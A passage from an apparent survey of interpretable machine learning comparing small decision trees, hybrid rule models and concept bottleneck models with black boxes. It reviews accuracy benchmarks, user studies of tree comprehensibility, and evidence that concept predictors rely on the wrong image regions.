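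Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, compare trees with black boxes on four tabular datasets with named inputs. No front end is involved, so any accuracy lost is due to the tree. The tasks are to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 (census), whether a young person exposed to violence will commit an offence (juvenile), whether a driver will accept a coupon, and whether New York police will frisk a person they have stopped. The black boxes are a random forest and two kinds of boosting, all tuned. The trees come from three greedy algorithms and have fewer than 30 leaves. The table shows the best accuracy for each type of model, in per cent.

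| Data | Test cases (approx.) | Best black box | Best small tree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 9,800 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 1.2 |
| Juvenile | 800 | 90.4 | 88.6 | 1.8 |
| Coupon | 400 | 77.4 | 67.8 | 9.6 |
| Stop-and-frisk | 16,000 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 2.3 |

On three of the tables, a small tree is about one to two points less accurate than the black box. The juvenile difference is about 14 people in a single test set, so chance could account for much of it. The coupon difference is too large for that, but it depends heavily on the choice of black box. XGBoost, a popular boosting program, got only 70.3 per cent there, which is 2.5 points more than the tree.

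### Rudin's case against the trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that complex models are often not significantly more accurate than much simpler ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, debts and past convictions, once someone has prepared the data properly. Many researchers assume that a readable model must be less accurate, which she calls a myth. She also objects to comparing CART, a tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and concluding that readable models are inaccurate.

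One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. A machine-learned list of three rules does about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

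This evidence is limited because COMPAS was designed by experts rather than learned from data by a machine-learning method, so a rule list that matches it may not match the best available black box. Rudin also cites more direct evidence from studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition on predicting credit default, asking entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team built a readable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches on that data.

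A benchmark on a fixed table can also miss some advantages of a readable model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data produced much larger gains. Small models also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If each entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of a typing error, the chance of at least one error is about 73 per cent on a form with 130 entries and about 3 per cent on a form with three.

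The readable model may not be a tree. The winning credit model, for example, was additive, meaning that it adds up separate contributions from the inputs. The coupon results do not refute Rudin, who denies only that a trade-off is inevitable. She allows that some field might need a complete black box, but writes that she has not met one in her work on health, criminal justice, energy and finance. This is one researcher's experience, and other kinds of problem may turn out differently.

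### Why a simple model may exist

Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use the effect to explain why accurate simple models might be common. They define the Rashomon set as

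{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ},

where F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's average loss on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is the extra loss that one is willing to accept. If the best of 10,000 possible models makes mistakes on 20 per cent of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that makes mistakes on at most 21 per cent. If 500 models qualify, the Rashomon ratio is 500/10,000, or 0.05.

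A large set of good models is more likely than a small one to include a model that people can read. Suppose one model in 1,000 is simple enough, and these simple models are scattered at random. A set of 10 good models would then have about a 1 per cent chance of including a simple one, while a set of 5,000 would have more than a 99 per cent chance.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption of random scattering. If all the simple models are bad, having many good complex ones doesn't help. The proofs of Semenova and colleagues therefore rely on assumptions about how closely simple functions can approximate complex ones. When those assumptions hold, a simple model exists that is nearly as accurate as the best complex one, but the proofs don't provide a way to find it.

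Since measuring the Rashomon set is often difficult, Semenova and colleagues suggest first running several standard algorithms. If they all perform about equally well without overfitting, the set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. Wang and Lin's results fit this advice. The black boxes were within 0.7 points of one another on the three tables where small trees did well, and up to 7.1 points apart on the coupon data, where the trees did badly. Four tables are too few to establish the pattern.

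Semenova and colleagues also found that as models get more complex, for instance as trees get deeper, the training error at first falls while the Rashomon ratio stays level or rises. After a turning point, the error barely changes and the ratio falls, because most of the additional models are bad. This happened in all 52 data sets they tried, and they suggest choosing the depth at the turning point.

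*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noise in the outcomes tends to make Rashomon sets larger, so practitioners who suspect noise can expect simple models to do well. Whether someone reoffends or repays a loan depends partly on later events that aren't in the data, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and the fine distinctions that only a complex model can draw may be of little use.

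The existence of many good models may also explain why Breiman found trees unstable. Rudin considers this instability an advantage, because an expert can choose the most sensible of several equally accurate trees. She notes that other researchers disagree.

### What provably optimal trees add

Even if a small accurate tree exists, a greedy algorithm may miss it. For example, suppose an alarm should sound when exactly one of two switches is on, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either switch leaves each group evenly divided between alarm and no-alarm cases, so the information gain is zero. A greedy algorithm may therefore split first on an irrelevant input, even though a four-leaf tree that tests both switches makes no mistakes.

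An optimal algorithm looks for the tree that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves).

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf improves the score only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point. The four-leaf alarm tree scores 0 + 0.04 = 0.04, while a single leaf scores 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51.

Trying every tree would take far too long, so these algorithms use branch and bound, which discards whole groups of trees at once. Suppose the best tree so far scores 0.20. If the finished leaves of a partly built tree already misclassify 15 per cent of all cases, and the tree will need at least six leaves, its final score can't be lower than 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21. The algorithm can then skip every way of completing that tree. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) describe their algorithm as the first practical one of this kind for yes-or-no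 inputs.

When a greedy tree does badly, the cause could be the search or the limit on size. The guarantee rules out the search as the cause when an optimal tree does badly on the training data, because no other tree with the same inputs has a better balance of error and size. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) compared both kinds on six small data sets. The optimal trees had higher training accuracy for a given number of leaves, and where that difference was clear, they were usually more accurate on new cases too.

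*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) suggests that the main benefit of optimal search is smaller trees. Without a depth limit, greedy trees became at least as accurate as optimal ones, but never as small. More training data widened the difference between the two kinds. Optimal search is therefore most useful to someone who needs a tree small enough to read.

Small optimal trees can also rival boosted models in accuracy. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses guesses from a boosted model of 100 depth-3 trees to narrow the search for an optimal tree, typically making the search 10 to 100 times faster. The resulting trees were about as accurate as the boosted model, and on the Broward County data they were sometimes more accurate on new cases. A boosted model with other settings might have been harder to match.

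*Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) combines optimal search with greedy splitting, which is faster but gives up some of the guarantee of optimality. The paper still proves that a purely greedy entropy-based method under the same constraints can't reach a better training score.

### Comparisons with tabular foundation models

Rudin wrote before tabular foundation models, which might have made black boxes harder to match. These are networks trained in advance on many tables. Given a new table's training cases as part of its input, such a network predicts the remaining cases without changing its weights.

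*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares one such model, TabPFNv2, with boosting on eight medical tables. Their scores, where 1 is perfect, were within 0.02 of each other on six tables. On the other two, both from intensive care, XGBoost scored higher, 0.819 to 0.773 and 0.792 to 0.741. On tables like these, a tree that matches well-tuned boosting is therefore not far behind this newer model, though later foundation models may be stronger.

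A ranking in *TabAbax* (2026) includes the explainable boosting machine, a readable model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, sometimes with terms for pairs of inputs. With default settings it scores 1,191.5, where higher is better. LightGBM, a widely used boosting program, scores slightly lower with its own default settings (1,183.8), and a tuned random forest scores 1,137.9. This supports the claim that readable models can perform about as well as common black boxes, but an explainable boosting machine isn't a single tree with a short path for each case.

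Another approach makes only the last step of a foundation model readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the final layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of the training labels. If past borrowers who defaulted carry 0.8 of the total weight, the predicted risk of default is 0.8. On 55 data sets, this performed about as well as existing foundation models. A reader can see which past cases determined the answer, but not how the network computed the similarities behind the weights.

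These comparisons show the accuracy a tree has to match on tabular data, but they don't measure how close a small optimal tree comes to it.

### Why the argument does not extend to pixels and raw text

Rudin herself treats images and sound differently, because their raw features are pixels and audio samples, and for such data the choice of algorithm strongly affects accuracy. A patient's age means the same thing in every row of a table, but the pixel in the tenth row and tenth column may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next. Moving the camera slightly also changes what each pixel shows. A short path of tests on single pixels therefore can't recognise a bird reliably.

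Many different networks may classify the photographs well, so their Rashomon set may be large. But its size is irrelevant if no small tree on pixels behaves like any of those networks, because the assumption that simple models can approximate complex ones then fails. Text has a similar problem, because a word's effect depends on its neighbours. The word tree that Grari and colleagues tested did far worse on film reviews than the language models.

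For images, Rudin recommends prototype networks such as ProtoPNet, and reports that they are about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. But Hoffmann and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's similarity scores can depend on details that people can't see.

### Sending only some cases to the tree

If a small tree is accurate on most cases and bad on a few, a designer can let it decide the easy ones and leave the rest to a black box. The output of such a hybrid is

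T(x) if x is in Ω, and B(x) otherwise,

where T is the tree or rule list, B is the black box, and Ω is the set of cases that T decides. Coverage is the share of cases in Ω. Papers on hybrids usually call it "transparency", which differs from Lipton's use of the word.

The hybrids of Wang and Lin use two sets of rules. If a case satisfies a rule in the first set, the answer is yes. If it satisfies a rule only in the second, the answer is no. A case that satisfies neither goes to the black box. Training looks for the rules that minimise

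error + α₁ × (number of conditions) − α₂ × coverage.

Suppose α₁ is 0.001, α₂ is 0.05, and a new rule with two conditions would raise coverage by 20 percentage points. The added coverage is worth 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010, and the penalty for the two conditions is 2 × 0.001 = 0.002, so the rule is worth adding if it raises the overall error by less than 0.8 percentage points. The method needs only the black box's predictions, so the company that owns the black box can keep its workings secret.

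Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, found this coverage hard to control. The search is partly random, and repeated runs with the same settings gave quite different coverage. They therefore let the user set a minimum coverage, such as 70 per cent, and use branch and bound to find the best rule list that meets it. A rule list is a lopsided tree in which one branch of every split ends in an answer. In the hybrid, cases that reach the last leaf go to the black box. They leave hybrids with full optimal trees to future work.

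They also compare two orders of training. If the black box is trained first, the algorithm can add rules that correct the black box's known mistakes. Training the rules first lets the black box specialise in the remaining cases by giving them more weight, for example by counting a mistake on one of them 2.72 times as much. This raised the black box's accuracy on those cases by up to 2.27 points.

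### Accuracy as coverage rises

Plotting accuracy against coverage shows how accuracy changes as more decisions become readable. For the census data, Wang and Lin found that the curve stays almost flat up to about 50 per cent coverage, with only one or two rules. For the juvenile data, accuracy rises very slightly up to 80 per cent coverage and then drops quickly. For the coupon and stop-and-frisk data, accuracy falls steadily from the start, so even partial coverage reduces it.

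Ferry and colleagues report similar curves. Their hybrids matched the black box's accuracy at about 70 per cent coverage on a version of the census task and on predicting who is employed. On the Broward County data, some hybrids were more accurate than the black box alone, perhaps because simple rules are less likely to overfit.

The table shows individual models from both papers. Accuracy and coverage are in per cent.

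| Data | Rules | Coverage | Hybrid's accuracy | Black box alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (Wang and Lin) | 2 | 71.6 | 85.0 | 85.6 |
| Juvenile (Wang and Lin) | 2 | 80.0 | 90.6 | 90.4 |
| Employment (Ferry and colleagues) | 4 | 73.0 | 73.7 | – |
| Reoffending (Ferry and colleagues) | 3 | 42.7 | 68.1 | – |

The juvenile improvement of 0.2 points amounts to about two people. The employment model is also a favorable example, because Ferry and colleagues chose it for its accuracy on the test cases.

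Wang and Lin also tested hybrids on text, using word counts as inputs. When the task was to predict whether readers would find a review useful, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster as the rules covered more cases. When the task was to predict a film's financial success from its reviews, the hybrid was slightly more accurate than the black box alone at low coverage, but the test set had only 124 films, so each film changes accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

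### The cases left to the black box

Suppose a tree decides 60 per cent of cases and gets 93 per cent of them right, while a network decides the other 40 per cent and gets 88 per cent right. The hybrid's accuracy is

0.60 × 93 + 0.40 × 88 = 91 per cent.

If the network alone would get 92 per cent of cases right, the hybrid is one percentage point less accurate but provides a readable path for three cases in five.

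Out of 1,000 cases, the tree handles 600 and makes 42 mistakes, and the network handles the other 400 and makes 48. More than half of the 90 mistakes therefore come from the network, whose reasoning nobody can read. If the network handled all 1,000 cases, it would make 80 mistakes, the same 48 plus 32 on the cases now given to the tree. Using the tree therefore adds ten mistakes but gives 600 cases a readable path.

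The cases without a path may well be the hard ones. When the rules are applied first, Ferry and colleagues intend them to pick out the easiest cases. People are likely to want an explanation most when a decision is close or wrong, and rules that cover 60 per cent of cases could cover few such decisions.

A hybrid's rules may also cover only one of the possible answers. In the census hybrid, both rules predict an income below $50,000. One applies to people with no capital gains or losses, at most 13 years of education, no bachelor's degree and a job outside technical support. The other applies to people aged 41 or under who have no capital gains, work under 40 hours a week and aren't married to a civilian spouse. The rules decide 71.6 per cent of cases, but the black box makes every prediction of a higher income. If a lender used this model to approve applicants with high predicted incomes,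 the lender could explain many refusals but no approvals. If the rules covered only approvals, it could explain no refusals. Designers should therefore report coverage separately for each answer.

A hybrid at least identifies the decisions that have no readable path, whereas a surrogate tree gives a path for every case, even when it disagrees with the model. Ferry and colleagues suggest that a committee of experts could regularly check the opaque decisions, which takes less work as coverage rises. In the invented example, the committee would check 400 cases instead of 1,000, and 12 per cent of those 400 decisions would be wrong.

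## Do people understand a system better when they are given a tree?

A readable tree is useful only if people can do something with it, such as check why a loan was refused or find a mistake in a diagnosis. Researchers who test this with people measure four outcomes: how well participants predict the system's output, how well they spot its mistakes, how fast they work, and how much they say they trust or like the explanation. A tree can improve one of these without improving the others.

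### Predicting what the system will do

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning*, recruited 231 people online and asked them to predict the behaviour of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Participants watched the car drive for a minute, then saw four eight-second clips and chose the car's next actions from five options. Afterwards they repeated the task with one of four explanations of the car's policy: a decision tree, a prose description, a simplified and indented version of the prose, or a program of if-else statements.

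In the second round, people with the tree got about 1.1 more predictions right, out of four, than people with the prose, and about 1.3 more than people with the simplified text. These estimates come from a regression that adjusts for participants' backgrounds.

Tambwekar and colleagues also scored how much people improved between the rounds. A correct answer given with full confidence adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 1, while less confident answers count for less. Someone who goes from two right and two wrong to four right, always with full confidence, improves from 0 to 4. Compared with people given the simplified text, people with the tree improved by 2.5 points more and people with the program by 1.4 points more.

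The benefit depended on the reader's computing experience. Tambwekar and colleagues report that participants with little experience scored about 2.2 points better with the simplified text than with the tree. However, they call this figure an interaction effect, which normally measures how much a gap changes between groups. On that reading, inexperienced participants would still do better with the tree, but its lead would shrink from 2.5 points to about 0.4. In either case, the tree gave little or no extra help to the people who most needed an explanation.

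Another format may also present a tree's logic better. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared binary trees with decision tables and two kinds of rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the answer for each, so a reader looks up the matching entry instead of following branches. Participants answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables than with the other formats, and voted tables the easiest to use.

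The participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. A designer who has built a small tree can show it to people as a table without changing any of its outputs. Tables can also get large, though, because five yes-or-no conditions give up to 32 combinations.

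### Spotting mistakes

A person needs to understand only the system to predict its output, but also needs some idea of the right answer to spot a mistake.

Wan and colleagues tested this with their neural-backed tree for CIFAR-10 photographs. Each participant saw three photographs, two that the model had classified correctly and one it had misclassified, and had to pick out the misclassified one. Some participants got the tree's path with its probabilities, such as "animal (90%), mammal (95%)", but without the last step, which would have named the class. Others got heat maps of the pixels that mattered most, along with class probabilities. Out of 600 responses for each method, people found the error 237 times with the tree and 87 times with the heat maps.

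People identified the photograph the model had got wrong 39.5 per cent of the time with the tree and 14.5 per cent of the time with heat maps, which Wan and colleagues describe as recognising mistakes nearly three times better. But one photograph in three was wrong, so random guessing would have succeeded about 33 per cent of the time. Most of the difference between the methods therefore comes from how badly people did with the heat maps. Wan and colleagues point out that a heat map usually highlights the main object whether the answer is right or wrong. That would explain why people did no better than chance, but not why they did so much worse, so something in the heat maps or the probabilities probably steered them towards photographs the model had got right.

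The test was also harder than it needed to be, because participants couldn't see the tree's last split, where about 37 per cent of its errors happen. If they guessed in those cases, they found about 43 per cent of the remaining errors.

In normal use, however, a reader would also see the final label. Someone looking at a photograph of a truck labelled "cat" doesn't need a path to know that the label is wrong. The survey shows that people can get some information from the intermediate steps, but not that the steps help once the label is visible.

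Wan and colleagues took their survey questions from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018), which studies how well people can detect a model's large mistakes and how closely they follow its predictions when doing so would help them. That paper tested linear models, which add up weighted inputs, so its findings on whether transparency helps people catch errors don't transfer directly to trees, where the reader follows a path instead of comparing weights.

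### Trust and preference

Wan and colleagues' other two surveys suggest that people often trust an explanation only because it sounds sensible, rather than because it has helped them judge the system.

In one of them, participants classified photographs so blurred that, without help, only 163 of 600 responses (27.2 per cent) were right. For another 600 responses, participants were shown both the ordinary network's answer with a heat map and the tree's answer with its path. The two answers always differed. The tree was right for 30 per cent of the photographs, the network for another 30 per cent, and both were wrong for the remaining 40 per cent.

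Participants agreed with the tree in 312 responses and with the network in 167. Wan and colleagues interpret this as an improvement in trust. But the two models were equally accurate on these photographs, so people had no good reason to favour the tree, and they followed it 52 per cent of the time although it was right only 30 per cent of the time. Their own accuracy rose to 42.5 per cent, but it is unclear how much the explanations contributed, because nobody in the survey saw the suggested answers without them.

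In the other survey, both models gave the same answer and participants chose which "expert" to trust based on its explanation. Of the 374 people who chose one of the two, 65.9 per cent chose the tree. For photographs that the models had classified wrongly, the share was 73.5 per cent, so people found the tree's explanation especially convincing when it supported a wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg described this danger, in which an explanation is more plausible than it deserves to be.

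These surveys matter because participants judged a system whose front end was a neural network. The same was true in HIVE, the study of prototype models, but in the car experiment the tree contained the car's whole policy.

People's opinions also differed from their performance in that experiment. Participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree, although people with the tree made better predictions. They found the program harder to use than any other format, and one complained that the program made them "second guess" their initial choice. One participant who used the tree said it drew attention to the other car that mattered most to the decision. This was correct, since the policy depends mainly on the closest car.

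Tambwekar and colleagues also varied the opening video. Some participants saw the car reach the finish line and others saw it crash, although the same policy drove the car in both. Those who saw it succeed had a more favourable attitude, but their predictions were no better. Answers to a questionnaire about attitudes can therefore reflect how well the system happened to perform as well as how clear the explanation was.

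### Speed and the size of the tree

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole: a hard tree, a decision list and a neural network. For each policy, participants predicted by hand the action it would take in five states. A real network would have taken too long to work through, so the researchers reduced the network's weights to two possible values and removed its nonlinear steps.

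Participants finished significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the simplified network, and rated both significantly higher for interpretability and usability. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The sample is small, but each person used all three policies, so differences between people don't affect the comparison. The main results don't include the share of correct predictions, so they don't show whether people predicted more accurately with the tree.

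How fast people can use a tree depends on what they need from it. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of this with 69 participants, who were computing students, data-mining experts or other IT specialists. Of these, 52 completed all 98 questions. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds, using familiar facts such as whether the animal has a backbone.

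| Task | Correct answers (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6 | 17.8 |
| Say what must change, must stay the same or doesn't matter for an animal to get a different class | 87.7 | 27.3 |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0 | 15.9 |
| Find the unusual property of some members of a class | 72.8 | 25.9 |

People made almost no mistakes when they only had to follow one path. They did worse when they had to compare paths or search the whole tree, and experience mattered more on those tasks. On the last task, the experts were right 89 per cent of the time and the students 64 per cent.

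The difficulty of a single question depended most on the depth of the deepest leaf that a person had to reach to answer it. Piltaver and colleagues compared classification questions that differed by one step in this depth while the number of leaves and branches stayed the same. People took significantly longer to answer the deeper question in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated it significantly harder in 16. This fits Wu and colleagues' decision to penalise path length.

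Across 11 trees, how difficult people found the whole tree to understand correlated more strongly with its number of leaves (0.97) than with its overall depth (0.57). A tree can therefore be easy to use for one case but hard to understand as a whole. Someone who wants to know why one patient was referred needs a short path, but someone who must approve the system before it is used needs a tree with few leaves.

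Names also affected how comprehensible people found a tree. When Piltaver and colleagues showed the same small tree with its real names and with meaningless ones, participants preferred the real names by an average of 1.54 points on a scale where 1 means "slightly more comprehensible" and 3 means "much more". A tree that splits on the unnamed features of a neural network always has the same disadvantage as the version with meaningless names. How the tree was drawn had an even larger effect, with participants preferring a diagram to a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.31 points.

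None of these trees had more than 11 leaves, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to much larger ones. A tree with two-way splits can have 16 leaves after only four levels, and VIPER's tree for Atari Pong has 385.

### Why simple logic can need a large tree

Some trees are large because they have to repeat the same tests in several branches. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady job and no debts, and also anyone who has savings and a guarantor. Two short rules describe this policy completely.

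A tree might first test whether the applicant has a job. If so, it tests for debts and approves an applicant who has none. An applicant with a job and debts may still qualify by having savings and a guarantor, so the tree has to test for those next. An applicant without a job may qualify the same way but is on a different branch, so the tree has to repeat both tests there, giving it seven leaves in total.

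The repetition gets worse with every alternative. If a tree takes n pairs of conditions in turn, its number of leaves is

L(n) = 1 + 2 × L(n − 1), with L(0) = 1.

A policy might accept applicants who meet both conditions in at least one of several pairs. In a decision tree, applicants who meet both conditions in the first pair reach a single leaf. The others fail either the first or the second condition, and each of those two branches needs a full copy of the tree for the remaining pairs. The tree therefore has 15 leaves for three pairs and 2,047 for ten, although ten lines of text could state the ten-pair policy. A reader also has to notice that the copies are identical, which is difficult if they are far apart on the page.

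A decision diagram avoids the copies by letting branches rejoin, as in Zhou and Chen's guideline graph. Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004), in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, used such diagrams to display credit rules that an algorithm had extracted from a neural network. The policy with ten pairs needs only 20 tests in a diagram, one for each condition. But several routes can lead to the same test, so a reader's place in the diagram no longer shows which route the case took.

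### Tests that a path does not need

A short path can still contain a test that has no bearing on the answer. Suppose a lender uses a tree that first tests whether an applicant missed more than three payments last year. The lender refuses anyone who did, then refuses everyone else whose income is below £20,000 and accepts the rest. For applicants with incomes below £20,000, the payment test makes no difference, because the lender would refuse them either way.

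An applicant who missed one payment and earns £15,000 follows the path "three or fewer missed payments, income below £20,000" to a refusal. The path records what the tree tested, but the refusal doesn't depend on the first condition, because the tree refuses everyone with that income, however many payments they missed. The applicant might wonder why a good payment record appears among the reasons for refusal.

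Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, call such a path redundant. They analyse a textbook tree with the same structure, which tells crosses from circles by testing whether y is above 0.73 and, if it isn't, whether x is above 0.64. One of its three paths is redundant. They list eleven other publications, including books and surveys, whose example trees also have redundant paths. These example trees were presumably chosen for their clarity, so the problem isn't confined to large or badly grown ones.

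To detect an unnecessary test, a program can first separate the paths that give the same answer as the case in question from those that give a different one, as *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) does for trees with single-input splits. It then drops one condition from the case's path. If every path with a different answer still contradicts at least one of the remaining conditions, the dropped condition was unnecessary.

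In the loan example, only one path ends in "accept", and it requires an income of at least £20,000. After the program drops the condition about missed payments, "income below £20,000" still rules out that path, so the dropped condition isn't needed. If the program drops the income condition instead, an applicant with three or fewer missed payments could be accepted, so the income condition has to stay.

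Repeating this for each condition in turn produces a reason that can't be shortened by removing another condition. It may not be the shortest possible reason, because the result can depend on the order in which the program drops conditions. Bassan and colleagues describe finding the shortest reason as NP-complete.

People could do the same check by eye, but they would have to look at branches that the case never entered. In the second task of Piltaver and colleagues' study, participants had to make a similar comparison to work out which facts didn't matter for moving an animal into another class. Students got 83 per cent of these questions right and experts 96 per cent, on trees with at most 11 leaves. A designer who shows people the path as the reason for a decision should therefore have a program remove the unnecessary tests first.

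## Does a readable tree explain the behaviour of the whole system?

A path without unnecessary tests shows which inputs determined the tree's answer. In a larger system, a network may have computed those inputs, and other components may act on the answer. Whether the path explains the whole system's behaviour depends on these other parts.

### Three conditions

Most systems that contain a tree fit the formula

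output = h(T(f(x)), g(x)),

where f computes the inputs of the tree T, g stands for any information that reaches the output without going through the tree, and h is whatever happens after the tree. In the simplest case there is no g, and h passes on the tree's answer unchanged.

The path through the tree explains the system's output if the inputs from f represent what their names describe, if nothing bypasses the tree through g, and if h doesn't override the tree's answer. Any of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

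In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) give an example of the first failure. When they put a black patch over a bird's tail in a photograph, the model's prediction of the tail colour didn't change. If a tree used this prediction, its path could include "the tail is brown" for a photograph with no visible tail.

The second condition fails in the concept embedding model. In the original design, defined in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the prediction depends on the input entirely through the concepts. A concept embedding model gives each concept a list of learned numbers as well as a score. A user sees the scores, but the final step works from the lists. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained a new final step on the scores alone. It identified 52.2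 per cent of the birds, while the concept embedding model itself identified 67.5 per cent. A new final step trained on the lists reached 68.6 per cent, so the lists contain information about the species that the scores lack. A tree grown on the scores would therefore give an incomplete account of the model's answers.

Kiruluta's orchestrator shows how the third condition can fail, since it can outweigh the tree's verdict after the tree has produced a path.

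An engineer can often find bypasses and overrides by reading the program that connects the parts. The first condition is harder to check, because the program doesn't show what a trained network's outputs mean. That condition fails if there is leakage or if a value depends on the wrong part of the picture.

### Does a concept's value depend on what it names?

A value labelled "tail colour" should change when the tail's colour changes and stay the same when only other features change. High concept accuracy doesn't show that the value behaves this way, because a network can predict the tail colour correctly by recognising the species from the head.

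In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an output, to examine which pixels the models used to predict each concept. They chose photographs whose concepts the models had predicted correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg colour" didn't highlight the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training, so pressure to encode the answer can't be the only cause.

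The evidence consists of example images rather than a count, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used a different method to make saliency maps and similarly concluded that the models could predict the length of a bird's bill without needing to see it.

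A more direct approach is to change the picture and measure how the value changes. Raman and colleagues first did this with artificial images in which each position holds either a triangle or a square. They chose the shapes independently, so the shape on the left gives no clue to the shape on the right. After full training, the models got every concept right. The researchers then searched for changes outside a concept's own region that would move its value the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average movement was at least 0.4 for every model, and more than 0.9 for networks with seven layers.

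This search finds the most harmful change, and the resulting image may not resemble any real one. Raman and colleagues also compared ordinary images that share a concept but differ elsewhere. Once training covered half of the possible combinations of concepts, the largest differences in the concept's value averaged about 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for photographs.

They also covered parts of the photographs. The table shows the average change in a concept's value. The label-free model gets its concepts from a language model and needs no human labels for them.

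| Model and data | Named part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free bottleneck, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Concept bottleneck, everyday objects | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model, everyday objects | 0.024 | 0.020 |

Covering the named part of a bird made hardly more difference than covering an unrelated part. The ordinary bottleneck did better with everyday objects such as bowls and spoons, perhaps because a bowl predicts a spoon less reliably than a bird's head predicts its tail.

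Raman and colleagues prove that a network can exploit such clues if concepts are strongly correlated. Suppose five other concepts each occur independently in half of the photographs, and each, when present, indicates the tail colour with 98 per cent reliability. About 3 per cent of photographs (0.5⁵) then have none of the five. By their bound, a predictor that never uses the tail can have an error rate of at most 2 + 3 = 5 per cent. Concept predictors on the bird data also have an error rate of about 5 per cent, so their accuracy is no evidence that they use the right parts.

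More recent tests support the same conclusion. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) deletes the region that shows a concept and measures how much the concept's score changes. According to Saralajew and colleagues, label-free models kept 87 to 90 per cent of the score after the deletion. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such models' ability to locate concepts as underexplored.

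### The effect of the training labels

Saralajew and colleagues trace part of the problem to the labels. Researchers who use the bird data normally give every photograph of a species the same list of concepts, chosen by majority vote across that species' photographs. A photograph may therefore be labelled with a leg colour even when the bird's legs are out of sight. The majority-vote labels match the original labels for individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time.

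Someone who correctly recorded what each photograph shows would therefore score far below 95 per cent on the usual labels. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score that high only by predicting what is typical of the species. If a tree then uses these predictions to name the species, its path may explain very little, because the front end has in effect already recognised the bird and the tree converts a list of that species' features back into its name.

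Saralajew and colleagues built a front end that calculates each value from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, to find out where the values come from. With the usual labels, 80 per cent of the head concepts they checked had their strongest patch near the head, but only 18 per cent of the body concepts had one near the body. The network was using the head as a substitute for other parts. With labels for individual photographs, the shares were 59 per cent for the head and 46 per cent for the body, but only 8 per cent for the tail and 4 per cent for the legs.

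Restricting the front end to small patches also lowers accuracy. A linear final step on its concept values identified 43 per cent of the birds, compared with 72 per cent when the front end could use the whole picture. The 43 per cent is close to the 37.5 per cent that Saralajew and colleagues got using only the annotated concept labels for each photograph. Those labels contain mistakes because only one person annotated each photograph, so 37.5 per cent is a rough guide to the accuracy the concepts can support, not an upper limit.

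### Attacks that change the concepts but not the answer

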